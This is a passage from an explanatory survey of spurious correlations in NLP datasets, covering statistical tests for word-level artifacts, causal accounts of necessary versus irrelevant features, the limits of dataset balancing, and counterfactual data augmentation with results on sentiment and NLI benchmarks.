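This value is 0.5 if the person never rejects a review and 1 if they reject every negative one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really writes or collects text this way, but the result resembles the effect of people's habits on a dataset.

Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the probability where it is, but makes the imbalance easier to detect. The standard test calculates

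z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected without any bias, and n is the number of occurrences. A value of 2 or more is unlikely to arise by chance for a single word. With two labels, p₀ is 0.5, and the numbers work out as follows.

| Rejection rate r | Share positive, 1/(2 − r) | Occurrences needed for z = 2 | z after 900 occurrences |
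|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 36 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 1,444 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 39,204 | 0.3 |

Gardner and colleagues define an artifact as a statistically detectable departure from the balanced share, so by their definition larger datasets have more artifacts even if nobody's habits have become worse. The last row also shows that a detectable imbalance may be very small. A word that favours one label by half a percentage point will fail the test in a large enough dataset, but a model gains almost nothing by using it.

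They applied the test to SNLI, where three balanced labels make p₀ one third. Because they tested 28,000 different words, they used a much stricter threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used, ranks words by this percentage alone and so favours extreme cases such as "nobody". The new test found many more artifacts, including very common words with slight imbalances. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

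A random sample of 24% of SNLI had far fewer artifacts than the whole dataset, as the formula predicts. Gardner and colleagues compared this sample with an equally large set of examples that an earlier method had classed as ambiguous and that had proved better for training models. The ambiguous set had even fewer artifacts. Since both sets were the same size, the difference can't be due to the number of occurrences, so this comparison is better evidence that artifacts matter than the raw counts are.

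To see whether models use the subtler artifacts, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models a single word, with the other sentence left blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment. This shows that the SNLI model had learned the correlations, but not that it would follow them when a real sentence supported a different label, since guessing from how often a word occurs with each label is sensible when that word is the only input.

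*UNMASK* provides more direct evidence because its edits remove a cue from a full example without changing the correct label. Of ten cues found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to whether a model uses it. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher in pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis than in other pairs. This was one of the strongest correlations, but neither model relied on it.

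Researchers still use the z-test to vet new datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of how well language models infer people's mental states, reports that the test flagged 1.16% of the words in its answer options, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% for three similar benchmarks. But the paper counted any word with a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, a threshold that would flag about 5% of common words by chance, so these percentages are weak evidence of cues in any of the four benchmarks.

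Gardner and colleagues suggest using more annotators because their individual habits may cancel out, although shared habits will not. They also show that, under strong assumptions, editing examples removes single-word correlations if about half of the edits change the label.

### Correlation without influence

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlation with the label is the wrong test for which features a model should ignore. Eisenstein, who also co-wrote the counterfactual invariance paper, uses an artificial language whose sentences consist of a food followed by a good or bad opinion of it. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the food and the opinion are correlated.

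| Sentence | Probability | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.375 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.125 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.125 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.375 |

With α at 0.5, the probability that a sentence about pizza is positive is 0.375/(0.375 + 0.125), or 0.75. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any sentence doesn't change the opinion. The food predicts the label without affecting it, so a classifier that uses the food will fail wherever people prefer sushi. Gardner and colleagues would also call this correlation spurious, so the two approaches agree here.

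They disagree about the adjectives. Suppose that people negate the adjective in 10% of positive sentences ("the pizza wasn't disappointing") and 10% of negative ones ("the pizza wasn't delicious"). Nine out of ten sentences with "delicious" are then positive. This is because people are more likely to say that something is delicious than that it isn't, not because annotators were careless or biased. The rule that every single-word correlation is spurious treats "delicious" and "pizza" alike.

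Eisenstein sees two differences between the correlation of "pizza" with positive sentiment and that of "amazing". It is easy to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but not one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Changing the adjective in a review also often changes the correct label, but changing the food doesn't.

Conversely, a word can affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose people negate exactly half of the adjectives in both positive and negative sentences. Four kinds of sentence are then equally common.

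| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

Suppose the sentences containing "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, and those containing "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing" are negative. None of these four words predicts the label on its own, but swapping the verb or the adjective in any of the sentences reverses its label. A model therefore shouldn't ignore "wasn't" just because the word is uncorrelated with the label.

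This shows that the competency condition can't be used to decide which words a model should respond to. The condition can still guide the design of a test, since these four sentences are the kind of data Gardner and colleagues want, where only combinations of words determine the answer.

Such perfect balance is also very unlikely. In Eisenstein's language, it requires the food to be unrelated to the opinion, negation to be as common in positive sentences as in negative ones, and exactly half of the adjectives to be negated. A larger grammar would add more conditions. Nearly every word in real text will therefore correlate with the label to some extent, and a rule against all such correlations doesn't help a developer decide which to address first. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though, on a plausible causal account of the task, changing them should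 not change the label.

Gardner and colleagues have a good answer for "delicious", because the frequency of negation can also vary between sources. If writers on a new website negate half of their adjectives, the word no longer predicts whether a review is good. Eisenstein accepts this as a reason to care about single-word correlations. Still, the pizza correlation reverses more easily. It would reverse if people on the new website simply preferred sushi, while "delicious" would become a sign of a bad review only if people negated it more than half the time.

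The causal approach also doesn't settle how a model should treat negation. In the artificial language, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the label, so the two have the same standing. Many researchers feel that a model may associate "delicious" with approval but shouldn't associate "wasn't" with disapproval. Eisenstein points out that neither counterfactual invariance nor the competency condition justifies this preference. One possible justification is that "delicious" is informative for only a few tasks, while negation appears in all of them and means something different for each.

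### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

To address the problem of negation, Joshi, Pan and He distinguished features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter but don't determine it alone. In a review that begins "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant, and a good model should give the same answer whatever the name is. The word "not" can be a feature of the second kind. If it is hidden in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", even a careful human reader can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time".

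Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature and a label y,

- the *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that replacing the feature changes the label, among texts that have both the feature and the label y;
- the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that adding the feature makes the label y, among texts that have neither.

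Both are averages over many texts, because a word's effect depends on its context. "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

| Feature | Label | PN | PS | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | Positive review | Low | Low | Ignores it |
| "!!" added at random | Neutral (NLI) | 0 | Low | Ignores it |
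| Negation word | Contradiction (NLI) | 0.8 | Low | Uses it together with the context |
| High word overlap | Entailment (NLI) | 0.7 | Low | Uses it together with the context |
| "The movie is brilliant" | Positive review | Varies | High | Relies on it |

Joshi and colleagues estimated the three numbers in the table by having a language model replace the feature in a sample of 20 examples and labelling the results themselves. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" to "liked", makes the pair neutral, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" does not. A sample this small is enough to distinguish 0.8 from zero but not from 0.7. The estimate also depends on which replacements the language model chooses. For example, if it replaces "not" with "never", the label stays the same and negation looks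 less necessary than it is.

Joshi and colleagues measure how spurious a feature is as 1 − PS. By this measure, almost every word is spurious to some degree, because context can nearly always override it. They therefore nearly agree with Gardner and colleagues, but draw a different conclusion. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" has learned a shortcut, but a model still has to use "not" to do the task. Counterfactual invariance is therefore the right aim for directors' names but not for negation, and a test that changes a feature and expects the same answer is suitable only for the names.

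A correlation can have both causes at once. In SNLI, "not" correlates with contradiction partly because negating a statement is one way to contradict it, and partly because hurried crowd workers used negation more often than they needed to. Veitch and colleagues' main guarantees assume a purely spurious association, but Joshi and colleagues argue that such associations are the exception in language tasks.

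*UNMASK* takes the opposite view, describing negation and word overlap as "logically independent" of the relation between the two sentences, unlike words of praise in a review. This is true in the sense that a hypothesis containing "not" can have any of the three labels. But the study's edits rewrite each example without changing its label, so they test whether a model depends on the original wording. They can't show that negation is irrelevant to the label, because the method discards any edit that changes the label.

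### What balancing and removal do to each kind

The distinction between necessary and irrelevant features is useful in practice mainly if the two need different treatments. Joshi and colleagues tested whether they do on MNLI with a large RoBERTa model, using word overlap as the necessary feature. They created an irrelevant feature by editing the data so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those pairs were neutral.

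They began with balancing, which means choosing training examples so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They divided the examples into those with the feature and those without it, made the three labels equally common in each group, trained the model on one group, and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for word overlap. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

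This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap examples may require recognizing that "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week", while low-overlap examples may require inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing may help with a necessary feature by training the model more on rare combinations, but it can't teach knowledge that the examples don't require.

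Another approach is to delete the feature from the network's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the feature in the representation, removed the direction that the classifier used, and repeated the process. After about 300 rounds, word overlap had become hard to detect, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, but less on all pairs together. Deleting "!!" did little harm, which suggests that the sharp fall was not simply the result of removing hundreds of directions from a representation of 1,024 numbers. When negation was deleted, accuracy stayed high for much longer and then dropped suddenly.

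They also measured how easily a separate program could recover each feature after various kinds of training. Higher scores mean the feature is easier to recover.

| Training method | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset of the data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Worst-group training | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

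(The last two methods give less weight to training examples that the cue alone predicts well.)

Every method meant to reduce reliance on word overlap left it at least as easy to recover from the model as before. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model must register the "not" to understand "not good", so a program can still detect the word in the model. If so, the ease of recovering word overlap, which Korakakis and colleagues also measured, is weak evidence of whether a model misuses it. The results for "!!" only partly fit the theory. Balancing and worst-group training made it much harder to recover, but the other two methods barely changed how easy it was to recover.

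### Why two tests of word overlap disagree

The same distinction helps explain why RoBERTa did much worse on HANS's non-entailed pairs than on MNLI's non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. Joshi and colleagues, who also tested BERT, counted overlap as high if more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
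|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa got 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs right, so it cannot simply equate high overlap with entailment. A test of a necessary feature has to vary the label, as HANS does, so it must also change something else in the sentences. HANS uses passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs such as "probably", and Joshi and colleagues report that such constructions are rare in MNLI. Sentence length is unlikely to be the problem, since the longer sentence in each HANS pair averages 9.2 words by Tu and colleagues' count. Unfamiliar grammar probably explains part of RoBERTa's low score on HANS.

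The MNLI score is also imperfect and may be too high. A hypothesis with 80% overlap can still contain a new word that reveals the answer. Even with complete overlap, a model can use other shortcuts. Of the 261 MNLI training pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing negation means a contradiction, without learning anything more about sentence structure.

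Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain all of the failures on HANS. BERT got every pair that only swaps subject and object wrong, though these pairs contain no unusual grammar and a model only needs to pay attention to word order to get them right. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". BERT therefore did use the overlap shortcut, but how often a model uses it depends heavily on the alternative available in the sentence. A HANS score is best read as accuracy on those particular constructions, not as a general measure of reliance on overlap.

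### How far can balancing go?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that trying to prevent shortcut learning by building datasets without single-word correlations either leaves shortcuts behind or removes what the model is supposed to learn. Their first example is a training set of four reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
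| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the competency condition. But a model can still classify every example correctly by memorising the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misclassify "not very good". It also has no basis for classifying "good" alone. Balancing single words is therefore not enough to prevent shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues distrust "good" because context can reverse it, and the same reasoning applies to "very good".

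Balancing pairs of words too can remove the information that the task depends on. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's next example, a model sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether they differ. Neither digit is informative alone, but the pair determines the answer. To balance the pairs, the dataset would have to include each pair with both labels. They do this by adding copies that begin with an asterisk and have the opposite label. A model could still learn a rule that uses all three symbols, but balancing groups of three would remove that too. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model can learn nothing from the dataset about how to predict the label.

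Nobody proposes going that far, so the open question is whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes the shortcuts and keeps the meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone could find such a degree, though they don't claim to have shown that none exists.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset builders deleted examples that existing models could solve easily, and larger models then solved what was left. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense in which a model picks the best ending for a short description, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to, it rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that larger models find subtler cues. But the larger models may also have understood the texts better, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

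Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. If someone had asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, the default answer would have been Joe Biden. The right answer would have been Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, or Josiah Bartlet if it was about the television series *The West Wing*. A model trained on a dataset in which every answer was equally common would learn no default. Most texts leave much of their context unstated, so readers often need defaults to understand them, such as the assumption that people are generally pleased to get a present. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes. The assumption that a nurse is a woman is also a default, but they think it is worth preventing because of the harm it does.

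This is a strong objection to removing every correlation from training data, but a weaker one to using the competency condition as a standard for tests, where the aim is to find out whether a model can override its defaults. Researchers have continued to balance datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists the 15 pairs of neighbouring words most strongly associated with contradictions in SNLI, each with that label more than 85% of the time, and treats them as artifacts to be corrected. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve performance on new data.

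They recommend training on more varied contexts, including negation, sarcasm and metaphor, instead of more balancing, so that a model learns when its defaults don't apply. They would also let models decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" and "surprise". It had to choose one of two labels, with no option to decline.

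### What the data cannot decide

The four papers all accept that a single word rarely determines the label, and that a model should not always treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what the model or data is for. A test of whether a model understands negation should use data in which "not" doesn't predict the label, but there is no reason to stop a model that sorts customer reviews from using "delicious".

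All the proposed rules require judgement. To apply the competency condition, researchers must decide what counts as a simple feature, a choice Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. The causal approach requires a causal account of the task, and estimates of necessity depend on which replacements count as reasonable. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the subject.

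Most researchers appear to decide informally which correlations a model should ignore. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers explained what was wrong with a spurious correlation. Papers could give more than one reason. About 44% objected that the correlation would not hold on new data, 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Only 4% used a causal definition.

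These reasons can conflict. The height of the tide predicts how bright the night will be because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is reliable and could be useful. Using a reliable correlation can also cause harm. Comments that mention minority groups are more likely to be abusive, which Bell and Wang describe as a stable fact about online abuse. A classifier that uses this correlation could do well on new data from many websites and still flag harmless comments because they contain the word "gay". Someone has to judge whether these errors are too harmful to accept, because accuracy on new data doesn't show that.

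Sometimes the training data contains no information about which feature to use. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a set of 200 examples in which a language model sees two numbers and must produce a third. In every example the answer is two more than the first number and two less than the second, so 8 and 12 give 10. Given 17 and 5, a model might answer 19 or 3, and both answers fit the examples. After ordinary training, a model with 8 billion parameters added two to the first number 65.3% of the time and subtracted two from the second 34.7% of the time.

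Gao and colleagues then stated the missing information in words, such as "the output should be derived from the first input parameter". During training, they rewarded the model for giving the right answer alongside the correct statement and penalised it for giving that answer alongside a misleading statement. When tested without the statement, the model followed the chosen rule at least 96% of the time, whichever rule they had chosen.

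The method was less successful on a more realistic task, diagnosing patients from written case histories. Some histories included an early suggestion from someone else, and in training these suggestions were correct 70% of the time. Gao and colleagues decided that the model should treat suggestions as hypotheses, not evidence. When the test suggestions were misleading, their method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% the same model reached without suggestions. A hospital might prefer a model that gives some weight to suggestions from experienced doctors.

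## What is counterfactual data augmentation, and what does it fix?

Gao and colleagues stated in words which feature their model should use, but developers can also put this information into the training examples. *Counterfactual data augmentation* means adding edited copies of examples to the training data. The model learns to ignore whatever changed if the edit leaves the correct label as it was, and learns that the changed words matter if the edit makes a different label correct.

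### Edits that keep the label

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The lawyer phoned the secretary because he needed a file", "he" probably refers to the lawyer, and changing "he" to "she" should make no difference. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested three systems on such sentences. The leading neural system scored 76.0 out of 100 when the answer fitted the stereotype for the occupation and 49.4 when it didn't.

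The training data probably contributed to this. More than 80% of the people it referred to with gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. Zhao and colleagues made a second copy of the data with the genders swapped, then trained on both copies. They replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". Swapping gendered words without changing the names can produce nonsense. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of a passage about Elizabeth in which "she" and "queen" become "he" and "king".

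Replacing the names reduced the gap between the two scores from 26.6 points to 21.3, and adding the swapped copy reduced it to 5.9. The system's score on ordinary text hardly changed. Its average on the test sentences didn't improve either, because the score on stereotypical sentences fell by about as much as the other score rose. The system had stopped relying on gender, but it could not learn from the swapped copies who is likely to need a file. On sentences where grammar alone determines the answer, the average rose from 78.3 to 85.1.

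### Edits that change the label

Kaushik and colleagues popularized label-flipping edits and called the result *counterfactually augmented data* (CAD). They showed each of 2,500 IMDb reviews, half positive and half negative, to two crowdworkers and asked them to revise it so that the opposite label became correct, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another turned a positive review negative partly by putting "deep" and "realistic" in sarcastic quotation marks.

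The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%. They dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable revision and kept one revision of each remaining review, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

For NLI, the researchers started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each of the two other labels, workers wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker produced a contradiction by putting the students on the soccer field. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set contained each original pair and its four revisions, with 6,664 revised pairs in total.

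The 713 participants earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole project cost $10,778.14. Revising a review took about five minutes in the pilot studies, so revisions paid about $7.80 an hour.

When two workers edited the same review, they mostly changed different words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one edited, and about 16% in the longest reviews. Most reviews express an opinion in several places, and there are many small ways to reverse it.

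### Why the cue cancels

In the earlier example, 20 of the 25 invented reviews containing "horror" are negative and 5 are positive. Editors reverse the opinion in each one but leave the genre alone, since it doesn't need to change.

| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 20 | 5 |
| Edited copies | 5 | 20 |
| Combined | 25 | 25 |

In the combined data, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label. A classifier that still gives "negative" a probability of 80% whenever it sees the word has an average penalty of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for one that ignores it. Minimising the average penalty therefore discourages the shortcut without any change to the training method.

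The editors don't have to know that "horror" is a cue, because every word they leave in place becomes balanced in the same way. The penalties of Veitch and colleagues lack this advantage. In simple classifiers trained on the original reviews, "romantic", "my" and "script" were also among the strongest predictors of sentiment. When Kaushik and colleagues added the revisions, such words stopped predicting sentiment.

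The cancellation requires about as many edited copies as originals. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "horror" in a set of 19,000 originals are negative. Adding 1,707 edited copies lowers that share only to about 75%. The edited copies also can't replace the originals, because on their own they contain the same cue in reverse.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show the same cancellation in a linear model. In a simple version, the label y is +1 or −1, and there is one relevant feature, r, and one spurious feature, s. Each equals y plus random variation with a variance of 1. The model predicts

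a × r + b × s

and training chooses the weights a and b that minimise the squared error. Since r and s look exactly alike in the training data, both weights come out at 1/3.

To flip a label, an editor moves r by −2y, to the average for the opposite class, and leaves s unchanged. In the edited copies, s now points to the wrong label. Across the originals and copies together, s is uncorrelated with both the label and r, and the best weights are a = 1/2 and b = 0. Joshi and He prove that the spurious weights become zero for any number of features if the edits change all the relevant ones, which real edits often don't do.

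### Results on reviews

Kaushik and colleagues compared several classifiers. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a learned weight for each word in the review.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
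| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on original reviews performed at chance on revised ones, and training it on ten times as many originals helped only a little. Adding revised reviews to the training data raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 87.3%. Even without them, BERT's accuracy dropped much less, possibly because its pretraining included text in which the cues didn't predict sentiment.

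The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered the SVM's score on ordinary reviews by 1.4 points and BERT's by 1.7. In the last row, 1,700 revisions among 19,000 originals helped the SVM less than they did in the balanced set, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Accuracy on revised reviews is weak evidence that a classifier has learned something general. The same pool of workers wrote the revisions for training and testing, so a classifier could score higher by learning their habits. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, so the revisions evidently had some recognisable features. Tests on text from other sources are more informative. The next table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 originals with classifiers trained on the combined set, which is the same size. ELMo is a language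 model slightly older than BERT.

| Test data | SVM, originals / combined | ELMo, originals / combined | BERT, originals / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7% / 77.1% | 79.1% / 78.4% | 80.0% / 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% / 66.5% | 69.5% / 70.0% | 79.3% / 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% / 87.6% | 82.0% / 87.2% | 85.3% / 89.4% |

The combined set was better in every case except ELMo on Amazon reviews, where it was 0.7 points worse. This is the pattern we would expect from the cancellation argument, because words such as "horror" have little to do with the quality of a kitchen appliance, while "awful" means much the same in both kinds of review.

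### Results on sentence pairs

For NLI, the revised premises are the harder test, because each hypothesis appears with more than one label.

| BERT's training data | Original SNLI pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Originals and revisions (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

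BERT trained with the revisions did better on revised premises than BERT trained on all of SNLI, which is 60 times larger. On revised hypotheses, the full SNLI training set still gave the best result. Training with the revisions lowered performance on ordinary pairs by 4.3 points compared with a training set of the same size, a larger drop than for reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a network on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy on SNLI was 69.0% after training on all the original hypotheses and 44.0% after training on the combined set. Part of that drop is due to the smaller amount of data, since training on 8,300 original hypotheses gave 60.2%. The remaining 16 points are due to the design of the revisions. Three of the five versions of each pair have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a network that sees only the hypothesis can't tell them apart. The network scored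 32.4% after training on the revisions alone, slightly below the 34.7% it would have got by always choosing the most common label.

### Do the edits pick out the right words?

The cancellation argument assumes that the words people edit are the ones that matter in every source. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) found a way to test this assumption in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They first asked why a model would use an irrelevant feature when a relevant one is available.

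Suppose a relevant and an irrelevant feature share a common cause, only the relevant one affects the label, and every source of variation has a variance of 1. A linear model that measures both features exactly gives the relevant one a weight of 1 and the irrelevant one a weight of 0. If the relevant feature is measured with random error that has a variance of 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because the irrelevant feature now helps predict the true value of the relevant one. Adding the same amount of error to the irrelevant feature moves the weights partway back, to 0.625 and 0.125.

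The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data represents the meaning of a review's words imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement error even though the words themselves are recorded exactly. They admit that the analogy is speculative. If it holds, replacing the edited words in the training reviews with random words should make a classifier rely more on unstable cues and do worse on new sources. Replacing the unedited words should harm performance on new sources less, or even improve it.

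| Words replaced in training | SVM: IMDb | SVM: Yelp | SVM: revised IMDb | BERT: IMDb | BERT: Yelp | BERT: revised IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 51.8% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| All edited words | 76.7% | 51.5% | 17.1% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 31.8% |
| All unedited words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Both replacements lowered its score on IMDb by about 10 points. On Yelp, it fell to chance without the edited words but improved slightly without the unedited ones. When trained without the edited words, it scored only 17.1% on revised reviews. A revised review keeps the unedited words of a review with the opposite label, so a classifier that has learned only from those words will usually give the old label.

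The strength of these leftover cues is less clear. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages in the first study, an SVM trained on the remaining text classified only 57.8% of the original reviews correctly, compared with 76.7% when they replaced the passages. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the SVM in the replacement experiment started from a higher accuracy (87.8%) than the one in the other experiments (80.0%).

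BERT's results are mixed. Replacing 10% to 30% of the unedited words raised its accuracy to about 85% on Yelp and over 92% on revised reviews, but replacing all of them lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points. That was still much less than the 31.4 points it lost without the edited words. The heavier replacement may have done so much harm because a review of mostly random words looks nothing like the text BERT was pretrained on.

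The researchers repeated the test using the words to which a neural network gave the most attention. For the SVM, replacing these words lowered accuracy on Yelp to 75.9%, and replacing all the others lowered it to 74.4%. Choosing words by attention therefore failed to separate stable words from unstable ones, whereas the human edits did so fairly well.

Automatic edits also failed to match human edits. Kaushik and colleagues used four programs designed to reverse the sentiment of a text and trained classifiers on the results. On Amazon reviews, the SVM reached 74.3% accuracy with the best program's edits, about the same as with more original texts (74.5%), and 79.3% with human edits. But these programs date from 2017 to 2020, and language models can now edit text far better.

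In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* (2025), Jaimes had GPT-5 mini rewrite SNLI premises and kept only the rewrites that two AI judges both accepted. The hypotheses stayed the same. Across the originals and rewrites together, a phrase such as "nobody is" goes with a contradiction only half the time. After extra training on these pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI examples, the share of test pairs in which a small model got both members right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other text. *CoBA* (2025) has a language model rebuild whole texts instead of making minimal edits, which is meant to weaken several cues at once, including gender.

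### Rewriting a text as another author

Language models have also made more ambitious label-preserving edits possible. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), Feder, Wald and colleagues used restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating. Using similar reviews as examples, a language model rewrote each review as if the reviewer had been more or less concise, so that mentions of the food were added or removed while the rating stayed the same.

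When the correlation changed at test time, the rewrites raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. On data without the added correlation, they lowered it from 85% to 84%. Having the language model write additional reviews instead lowered accuracy on the changed data to 62%, so the benefit came from breaking the correlation, not from more text.

Medical notes are harder to rewrite. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitates this doctor's notes may invent a high reading for a healthy patient, which changes the diagnosis as well as the style. Feder and colleagues dealt with this by matching patients with similar medications and test results who had the same caregiver at first but different caregivers at discharge. They then estimated

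patient A's earlier note + (patient B's discharge note − patient B's earlier note)

where each note is a list of numbers that represents its content. The difference in brackets stands for what B's second caregiver would have added to A's record. On notes from another hospital, a classifier trained with these estimates had precision more than 7 points higher and recall more than 8 points higher than one trained on the original notes alone. It also did better than classifiers trained with an MMD penalty or worst-group training. The method depends on the two patients really being comparable, which nobody can fully check.

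Similar edits are now used to train reward models, which score the answers of language models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes one approach, in which developers paraphrase or reformat an answer and label the two versions a tie. They still have to guess which cues the reward model might use, and it is hard to be sure that a paraphrase has kept the content.

### Comparing the two kinds of edit

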